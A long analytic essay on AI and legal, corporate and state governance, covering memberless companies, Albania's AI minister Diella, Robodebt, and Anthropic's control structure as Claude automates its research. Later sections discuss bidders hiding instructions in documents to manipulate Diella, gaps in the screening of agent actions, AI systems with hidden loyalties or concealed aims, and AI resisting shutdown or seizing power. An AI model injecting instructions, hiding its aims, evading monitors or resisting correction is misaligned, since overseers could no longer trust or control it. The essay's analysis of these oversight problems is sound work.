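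In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The others can be companies. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity, which makes it harder to register an imaginary one. British directors can delegate tasks, but they keep a duty to supervise them. A court confirmed this in 1999 when it disqualified former directors of Barings, a bank that had collapsed after a trader, Nick Leeson, hid enormous losses. Directors who have no idea how their AI system makes decisions would struggle to show that they had supervised it. (Some state bodies have given an AI a seat on the board, which the next section covers.)

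The duties that managers owe an LLC and its members offer little protection against bad management. Delaware allows an operating agreement to remove nearly all of them, and a memberless LLC has no members to enforce the rest.

### How a court found someone to sue

In 2023 an American court gave judgment against Ooki DAO, an organisation that ran largely on software. Its program for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices was first offered by a company called bZeroX. In August 2021 bZeroX's founders handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software on a blockchain. This group later took the name Ooki DAO. One founder had said that regulators would have nothing to demand from the company after the transfer, because the community would be running everything.

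The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the commission delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge also had the commission serve the two founders, who held tokens. He then accepted that the DAO had received proper notice and could be sued as an unincorporated association, roughly a group of people acting together for a common purpose. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

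A default judgment is a weaker precedent than one made after a full trial, though outside groups did argue against treating the DAO as a defendant. The ruling still shows that founders can't escape the law merely by giving an organisation no legal form. Doing so may increase members' risk, because a court can treat an informal business as a partnership, in which each partner is liable for all of the debts. In a separate case about a theft from the same platform, another judge allowed users to pursue a claim against token holders on that basis.

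The court could look for people behind Ooki DAO because people had voted in it. *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* raises the possibility of AI systems one day casting most of the votes in such an organisation. Wyoming already lets a DAO register as an LLC, and Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the school's clinic has explored whether an AI could be the managing member.

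A memberless company would be much easier to name as a defendant than Ooki DAO, because it has a registered name and address. Getting it to pay could be harder. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that a robot is ordinarily property, so nobody can sue it. The victim would normally sue its owner, but here the owner is a company that the robot runs. If the robot has already moved the company's money elsewhere, the victim can win the case and still have nothing to collect.

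Bayern suggests that states could make memberless companies pay an annual fee, accept lawsuits at a digital address and satisfy any judgments as conditions of staying in business. Requiring them to hold insurance would protect victims better, because the threat of closure would do little to deter a company with no money and several copies of itself. It may also be unclear who should get the assets if the company stops working. Fagan notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) that property law can reassign abandoned property when nobody can trace its owner, but that AI systems able to copy and govern themselves complicate this.

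### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies and courts from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses the Idaho and Utah laws as it criticises the view that personhood depends on genetics. It favours a theory under which an AI could qualify if it developed morally relevant interests, or if treating it as a person benefited society.

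These laws probably do not prevent a memberless company, because the founder asks the state to recognise only the company, not the program, as a legal person. States have recognised companies this way for centuries. Idaho and Utah have also based their LLC laws on RULLCA, the model law that Bayern's procedure relies on.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is better targeted because it would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also bar an AI system from owning property, being a legal person or marrying. Responsibility for harm would stay with the people and companies that develop, own or use the system. A court could reasonably read the ban on AI managers as covering an operating agreement that hands every decision to a program.

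Even so, Ohio's rule on managers would normally cover only companies formed in Ohio. LoPucki's argument about competition would apply, since a founder could register in another state and still do business in Ohio. Ohio could close much of that gap by requiring every company operating there to name a human who answers for it, wherever the company is registered.

A ban on AI managers also needs a workable definition of management. Bayern points out that companies already follow complex formulas that nobody fully understands, for example to calculate the owners' pay. He asks how a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. But the law often sets cutoffs on a continuous scale, as speed limits do. Legislators could require that at least one person has the practical power to stop the company.

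### The case for letting AI own property

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage would protect people. Their argument concerns future systems that pursue their own goals and could harm people on a large scale, not the AI systems that run shops today.

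At present, people can switch off or retrain an AI system whenever they like, and anything it earns belongs to someone else. If its goals differ from theirs, it has good reason to resist before they act, which gives them good reason to act sooner. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other's promises, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs keep what they earn and enforce contracts in court. Each side would then gain from future trade, and would lose all of those gains by attacking.

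A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose that trade is worth v a year to the AI and that it values each year's gains at a fraction d of the previous year's. Peaceful trade is then worth

v / (1 − d)

in total. If v is 1 and d is 0.9, that comes to 10. An AI that could seize assets worth 8 by attacking would do better to keep trading. But if people have less and less to offer and v falls to 0.3, trade is worth only 3 and the attack pays.

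The argument therefore depends on people remaining useful trading partners, which is least certain with the most capable systems. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. Under standard assumptions this guarantees some gain from trade, but the gain may be small, and an AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use. For the argument to hold, the AI must also expect the courts to enforce its rights, and people must remain strong enough for their courts to enforce its debts.

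Property would partly answer LoPucki's worry about deterrence, because an AI with savings has something for a court to take. It would also create the wealthy, independent AI systems that he fears. He points out that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on elections, so a rich memberless company could help to defeat a law against memberless companies. Salib and Goldstein propose economic rights rather than a vote, but under current American law money already buys some political influence. (A later section considers AI systems that own themselves in a largely automated economy.)

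Other critics prefer to keep responsibility with people. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* argues that the law should treat AI as a tool, and that courts should reaffirm that ordinary product liability applies to it. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

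That objection is strongest if the AI's liability replaces its developer's. If victims could claim only against the AI's own savings, the developer would have less reason to make the system safe and might prefer it to have no savings. A legislature could avoid this by letting victims claim against both, much as the victim of a careless delivery driver can usually sue the driver and the employer. The developer and the AI would then both stand to lose money if the system caused harm.

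## AI systems in public office

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to present an AI system, Diella, as a government minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". A month later, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced that an AI system had joined its board as a voting member. Neither system has the legal status its title suggests, so people still hold formal authority. It is less certain that they hold effective authority, because a public body can fail badly to correct its own software, as happened in Australia with a much simpler program.

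### A minister without legal existence

Diella's position is based on two presidential decrees. The first, dated 12 September 2025, appointed Rama as prime minister and made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The second, three days later, appointed the cabinet. The Albanian Government website gives Diella the title Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella, arguing that the president had created a new kind of ministry without a basis in the constitution. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) prints the court's statement. The judges found that the passages legally affected only Rama and so were not general rules the court could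 review. They also found no actual office-holder whose eligibility they could examine.

The full reasons followed in November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public tenders, with no legal capacity or rights of its own. It also lacks the assets, organisation and legal liability of a ministry. The opposition therefore lost largely because Diella is not legally a minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the passages.

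The court added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. If an official adopts an unlawful recommendation from Diella, a bidder would have to challenge the official's decision. Nobody can sue Diella or dismiss it the way parliament can dismiss a minister, but Rama can have it switched off, and parliament can remove Rama. The actor Anila Bisha took the government to court over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. The government denies misusing them.

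### Diella's planned part in a tender

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. Pillay (2025), in *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government*, reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, built it with Microsoft by adapting one of OpenAI's GPT models. The agency planned to use it for four tasks in each tender:

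- drafting the terms of reference, which describe what the state wants to buy
- specifying which companies are eligible to bid
- setting the maximum price
- checking the documents that bidders submit

A human procurement expert would sign off on the recommendation at each stage, and the system would log it.

The decisions on the list do not include choosing the winner, but they can largely determine who wins. Suppose eight companies could supply a hospital with scanners, and the eligibility rules demand ten years' experience with one particular type. If only two companies have that experience, the rules exclude the other six before anyone bids. The expert might find nothing wrong with the wording and would have to check which companies it excludes. That takes time, and an expert with a long queue of tenders has the same reason to approve them without checking as the overloaded principals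 in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Albania seems not to have started using Diella for this work, so there is no evidence yet about whether it reduces corruption. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the government had not yet fully explained how it would oversee tenders. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has since announced a start date for AI in procurement, but reports of the date conflict. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* gives it as this autumn, while *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, gives it as autumn of next year. Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant for procurement, Gjoni, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

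### Charges against the agency's leaders

In December 2025 a court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest, in a case involving what Tirana Times (2025) describes as an alleged criminal network at the top of the agency. Prosecutors have investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, worth up to about €59 million in total. They allege that officials and two businessmen picked winners in advance, inflated the value of contracts and used threats and violence against competitors (Tirana Times, *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus*, 2026).

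IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that officials allegedly took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development.

Police arrested both businessmen in the summer of 2026. A court had approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later overturned part of that decision. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August. Rama replaced the agency's director but expects her to "come out clean", according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s PM Introduces New AKSHI Director Amid Ongoing Investigation*. She still had to report to prosecutors twice a month in October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*.

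### Whether anyone could corrupt the software

Rama argues that Diella needs no pay, has no personal interests and "has no cousins". This is a serious argument in a country where officials come under pressure to favour relatives. A program also has no use for a bribe or a later job with the winning bidder.

The people who build and configure an AI system may still have relatives they want to favour. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade, but Diella is different*, by Kayser-Bril, points out that somebody could alter the code or the training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. Suppose 100 officials each handle ten tenders a year, and five of them take bribes and rig every tender they handle, so 50 of the 1,000 tenders are rigged. Now suppose one system handles all 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the person who configures it is corrupt and rigs every tender.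 The expected number of rigged tenders is still 50, but there is now a 5% chance that all 1,000 are rigged.

Having one system makes inspection easier. An auditor can rerun an old tender with the bidders' names swapped and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with an official. The auditor would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the original bids, and would have to be independent of AKSHI. In October 2025, DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

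A dishonest bidder might not need help from inside the agency. Language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so a bidder could hide a line in its paperwork telling the model to accept the bid. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office, believed customers who merely claimed to speak for their department.

Criminals could also bypass the software. If threats keep a rival from bidding, an impartial system will fairly assess whichever bids remain.

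### An AI vote on a Kazakh board

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's shares in its railway, oil and uranium companies, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund trained it on internal documents going back to 2008, including earlier board decisions.

Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors, so SKAI's vote presumably can't count towards a majority, even if the minutes record it. Suppose eight human directors split four to four over selling a stake in an airline. If the fund treated SKAI's vote for the sale as decisive, an opponent would have a good argument that the board had never approved it. If the vote is only advice, the human directors still have to break the tie.

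The human directors are also accountable for the board's decisions. They can be liable to the company for losses their decisions cause, although the law generally excuses a director who voted against the decision. The government, as the fund's only shareholder, can also replace them if they follow SKAI in making a bad investment. SKAI has no money to pay compensation, and losing its position would not be a penalty for it.

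Advice can still carry authority in practice, especially when the adviser has read seventeen years of files and the directors have had only a weekend to read the board papers. Directors may feel obliged to explain why they disagree with SKAI, but can cite its analysis when they agree. If the fund's managers choose SKAI's instructions and the documents it reads, they also have a conflict of interest, because the board is supposed to supervise them. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, avoided some of this confusion in 2024 by giving its AI system, Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer's seat.

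### How Robodebt created false debts

The best documented failure of accountability in automated administration is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used a simple calculation rather than AI. From 2015 to 2019, it demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It compared the earnings they had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips, which could be years old, the scheme divided the annual income equally among the fortnights.

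Consider someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. The annual income is A$26,000, so averaging records A$1,000 in every fortnight. Under roughly the rules of late 2016, a single unemployed person received A$528 a fortnight and could earn A$104 without losing any of it. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of the next A$150 and by 60 cents for each dollar after that. Earnings of A$1,000 would therefore reduce it by

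0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 746 = A$522.60

| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit received | Benefit allowed after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | – |
| Next 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$528 | A$5.40 |

The person received the right amount but now appears to owe 13 × A$522.60, or about A$6,800. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their income has changed.

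Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for records. At its peak, the automated scheme started about 20,000 checks a week and left recipients to disprove the debts. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million paid on 470,000 debts. It settled a class action that year for a further A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

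### Why the warnings had no effect

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its report shows that officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began.

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging would not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

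Warnings also came from inside the agency. Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain what was wrong. She did what the bookkeeper in the first section is supposed to do, but the program could keep sending letters without her cooperation.

Outside checks failed for other reasons. The Commission found that the departments misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, about the scheme's legal position. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal could have produced a public precedent, but the department did not appeal and continued to average other people's incomes. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

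The government conceded only in November 2019, after one recipient, Deanna Amato, took it to the Federal Court. Better software would not have solved this problem, because several people had the right information and those with the power to stop the scheme ignored it, concealed it or failed to ask. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the principal lacks information.

### Reasons and appeals

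A shop that overcharges loses customers, and the loss appears in its accounts. Robodebt's false debts initially appeared in the budget as savings, and the people who paid them had no other welfare agency to turn to. Citizens can vote against a government, but an election is a slow way to correct one person's debt. (A later section considers what happens to their influence if states stop depending on their labour.)

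Public law partly makes up for this. A firm may generally do anything the law doesn't forbid, while a public body needs legal authority for what it does to people. Many countries also require officials to give reasons for decisions that harm someone and let that person appeal. Reasons are useful because the person can check them. For example, an unemployed person can use a bank statement to disprove the claim that they earned A$1,000 in the first fortnight of March. Robodebt's early letters did not explain the averaging, and they left out the phone number of the staff who handled the cases.

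A language model can easily write reasons for its conclusion, but they may not describe how it reached that conclusion. If Diella's checks exclude a company, the company would need to know which rule it failed and which document showed this, so that a person can verify both. Pillay reported that the government had not clarified how citizens could review the system's explanations.

The law must also attribute each automated decision to somebody. Australia's social security law treats a computer's decision as that of the department's head. Without such a rule, a citizen may have no valid decision to rely on or appeal against. In 2018 an Australian appeal court considered a letter, produced from a computer template, that seemed to excuse a taxpayer from further interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had thought about the interest and reached a conclusion.

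An appeal then needs a person with the power to reverse the decision. Carney had that power, but only over the case in front of him. When one program applies the same rule to hundreds of thousands of people, a successful appeal should also require the agency to review the rule, and preferably to suspend it during the review.

Appeals also depend on people being free to bring them. Albanian bidders can complain to a Public Procurement Commission, which can overturn a tender decision. But according to IntelliNews, prosecutors suspect that criminals kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him drop his challenges to over a dozen AKSHI tenders. If the government published the criteria, bids and Diella's recommendations for every tender, journalists and other companies could spot rigging even when the losing bidder is too frightened to complain.

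## Anthropic, an AI company whose own models do much of its work

Anthropic owns the model that does much of its work, while Andon Labs rents the models that manage its shop and café. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and leads part of the research that produces the next Claude, so mistakes in its work could carry over into its successors. Anthropic did not let Claude make purchases on its own in the office shop, and it still supervises Claude's research. Seven founders and a small trust hold most of the formal control of the company, but they can do less with that control if they don't know what the AI is doing.

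### How much of the work Claude does

In June 2026 Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By the autumn the figure was 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which cites the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Infobae's October report on the filing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%, and says each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers now spend more time directing Claude and reviewing its code.

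Research has sped up far less than coding. In August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two speedups can differ this much because writing code is only part of research, which also includes choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking them. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes that part 45 times faster, the project still takes 0.6 + 0.4/45, or about 61%, of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast.

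Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that it would need a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it was seeing.

A better measure of control is how often Claude directs the research. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Reuters gives 1% in March). Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The scale has separate levels for work in which AI collaborates with people, work it leads under human supervision, and work it does fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of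 work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is too large to be only a quirk of the ratings, but the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. A Claude model that judges who led a project may share the blind spots of the Claude model that worked on it, as the AI chief executive in the office shop shared Claudius's. People could check this by rating a random sample of the projects. The figure also doesn't show which work Claude leads. Leading a quarter of routine tests would matter much less than leading decisions about what the next model should learn.

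Claude's judgement about research is improving. The Next Web describes an internal experiment that compared Claude with human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to hand more of its work to its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

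### The trust, the founders and the other shareholders

Anthropic has five classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two of the classes have only one share each, and those two shares control the company.

| Holder | Class | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
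| Company owned by the seven co-founders | F (one share) | 50.1% on most other matters | No |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters | No |
| Public shareholders, and the co-founders personally | A | At most 49.9% on most other matters | Yes |
| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make sure the company pursues its public purpose as well as profit. The trust has five trustees, with one seat empty in October 2026. They have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove most of its directors. The trust's power has no end date.

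Through their share, the founders decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on, including who fills the remaining board seats. They would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every public shareholder voted against them. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, so public shareholders in effect decide. The founders lose this power once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. While exactly three remain, two of them could presumably decide how to cast all of the joint company's votes.

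The founders can keep this power while giving away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the vote. Grossman and Hart treat control as what ownership gives the owner, but the founders' control hardly depends on how much of the company they own.

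The trust's control of the board is less secure than its right to fill most of the seats suggests. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats just before the company went public. One of those four was vacant, so the trust's three directors sat with three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's governing agreement is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it would run the company only after enough founders had left.

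OpenAI also puts a body with a public mission above a for-profit company. Its non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors under an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also owned about 26% of the company at the time, so it gains if the company makes money. Fortune (2026) reports that before Anthropic went public, a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust. It also quotes a critic who expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to loosen their agreement if it hinders share sales.

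Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors pursue aims besides profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could still sue the company for damages, but not for neglecting its public purpose of benefiting humanity.

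### What each body could find out or stop

If Claude did nearly all of Anthropic's research and wrote most of the reports on it, the trustees could still replace most of the board, which could dismiss the chief executive. Both steps take time, and the trustees would first need to know that something was wrong. They would rely on the directors to tell them, but the directors rely on managers, who would rely on Claude.

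The trustees also have little background in building AI. The chair runs a global health organisation, and the others are a former head of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can probably tell when an executive is avoiding a question, but they would need their own technical advisers, with access to the original records, to judge whether a model's training went as intended.

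Two of the founders are better placed to act quickly. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board, so they can stop a project without waiting for a shareholder vote. But they would have difficulty knowing which project to stop. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform, according to KSL. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out, making more than a billion decisions in the month, or nearly 400 a second, which is more than anything but software can check.

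The screening blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day, which a small team could read. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. If all the blocked actions were harmful and the screening caught 90% of harmful actions, it would have missed about 2,400 that month. Anthropic could estimate the actual catch rate by having people read a random sample of the actions the screening allowed, or by planting harmful actions to see how many it catches.

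Engineers still learn a lot directly by reviewing Claude's code and noticing when something is odd. The Next Web reports that this review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, slow Claude down or let AI do more of the reviewing. The last option is the cheapest, but it would leave staff knowing less about what they are building.

Automation could also change who wins a vote. If founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the employees are a check on the founders, who need their support. If only current staff can vote, and the staff shrinks from thousands to a few dozen whom the founders chose to keep, the founders could get that support much more easily. The trust would then be weaker even though the voting rules had not changed.

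Anthropic has an advantage over a firm that rents its model, because no outside supplier can change or withdraw Claude. It can also go back to an earlier version. But an earlier Claude might not understand systems that a later one had built, and Anthropic's engineers might not either. In that case Anthropic would depend on Claude despite owning it, much as a mine's owner depends on the indispensable manager in Hart's example.

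### Leaders who no longer need staff

A leader who has full control of their AI may be more dangerous than the leaders discussed so far, who know too little about theirs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. The argument covers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of any top AI company.

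Anyone who wants to seize power today needs other people's help. Soldiers and civil servants have to carry out the orders, and enough of the population has to keep working. Many of them may refuse. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's agreement.

The same applies inside a company. Suppose a chief executive wants to put something improper into a model's training and needs help from 20 engineers, each of whom has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If copies of one AI model do the work instead, and a request that persuades one copy persuades them all, the chance is 80%. Real engineers influence each other, so their chance of all agreeing should be higher than 1%, but replacing them with copies of one model would still remove most of the protection.

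Forethought identifies three dangers, which make each other worse:

- **Loyalty to a leader.** Developers could build AI systems that openly put one person's orders first. A company might train its AI engineers to obey any legal instruction, for example, because managers thought that further ethical limits would slow the work.
- **Hidden loyalty.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could have it make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to later ones, including systems that the military eventually buys.
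- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the use of far stronger models than anyone else. Rising costs may leave only a few developers, and their leaders may exempt themselves from the limits they put on staff.

Hidden loyalty is the hardest of the three for the trust or the board to deal with, because every report and test could look normal. A rule that AI must obey the law might not prevent it, since adding a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

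When Forethought published the argument in April 2025, secretly changing a major model to have hidden aims was still hard. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Changing a major model would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would have noticed. Claude now does much more of that kind of work at Anthropic, so colleagues are less likely to notice a secret change, although people still supervise the work and could catch one.

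### Remedies and who could remove them

Forethought first proposes writing rules for AI systems before they are capable enough to help with a coup. Developers should train them to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build hidden loyalties into AI systems. No single person should command enough military AI to take over a country, and armed forces should buy from several developers so that one hidden loyalty can't affect all of their systems.

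The second is to enforce these rules technically. Different teams should control different stages of a model's development, and several people should review the code. Outside auditors should be able to examine the model, its training data and the history of the code. Security has to restrict even the company's most senior executives, who can otherwise demand access that nobody else has. A developer can also store a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places to show whether anyone has changed it later.

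The third is to give more people the knowledge and power to object. Companies should tell legislators, government experts and auditors what their strongest internal models can do. Staff should keep a say in development even after AI could replace them. AI systems should alert someone independent if a user asks for help with a coup.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might be able to remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this for many of them, but replies that some, such as contract terms with a government, need another party's consent to change, and that removing the others would attract attention. It adds that many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so preventing the opportunity helps. This reply is convincing about opportunists but less so about someone who has planned for years. At Anthropic, the test would be whether the trust's directors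 could stop the founders from weakening security and would hear about it in time.

AI staff might also be a better check on a leader than human staff. If a model refused 999 out of 1,000 improper requests, replacing the 20 engineers with it would cut the chance that a single attempt succeeds from about 1% to 0.1%. But a leader can reword a request and try again, and after 1,000 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A human engineer would remember the first attempt and might tell someone. The AI's refusals therefore protect the company only if the requests are recorded and somebody outside the leader's control reads them.

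It is also hard to define what a loyal AI should do. Leaders have legitimate authority, and an AI that refused too many orders would be useless to an army or a company. In a constitutional crisis, when courts and the government disagree about what is legal, it may be unclear whom even a well-designed AI should obey.

Sharing the strongest models more widely is also risky, because a model that helps a legislature find weaknesses in its computers could help a criminal attack them. Forethought would widen access to dangerous abilities, but only to staff, auditors and officials from different branches of government. That seems a reasonable compromise, although each additional user could leak or misuse the model.

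Some people worry more that AI will seize power for itself. Forethought accepts that a coup leader might rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take control. This risk gives even a selfish leader a reason to want audits, since an AI with a hidden loyalty might not be loyal to the person who ordered it.

### Checks from outside the company

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to control in tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping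 a model internal does not make it safe.

The public learnt of these doubts because employees had them and reporters could find out, which shows why human staff are useful as a check. The employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would increase the exclusive access that worries Forethought. For now many employees have access, which is much safer than if only a few executives had it.

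*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by AI companies. OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that Claude leads.

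Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could redact anything that was not public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material, but readers often cannot check the evidence behind them.

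METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR was less reassured than the company, and thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A company under competitive pressure has a reason to decide that it has not quite reached such a threshold, so a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. Separately, METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

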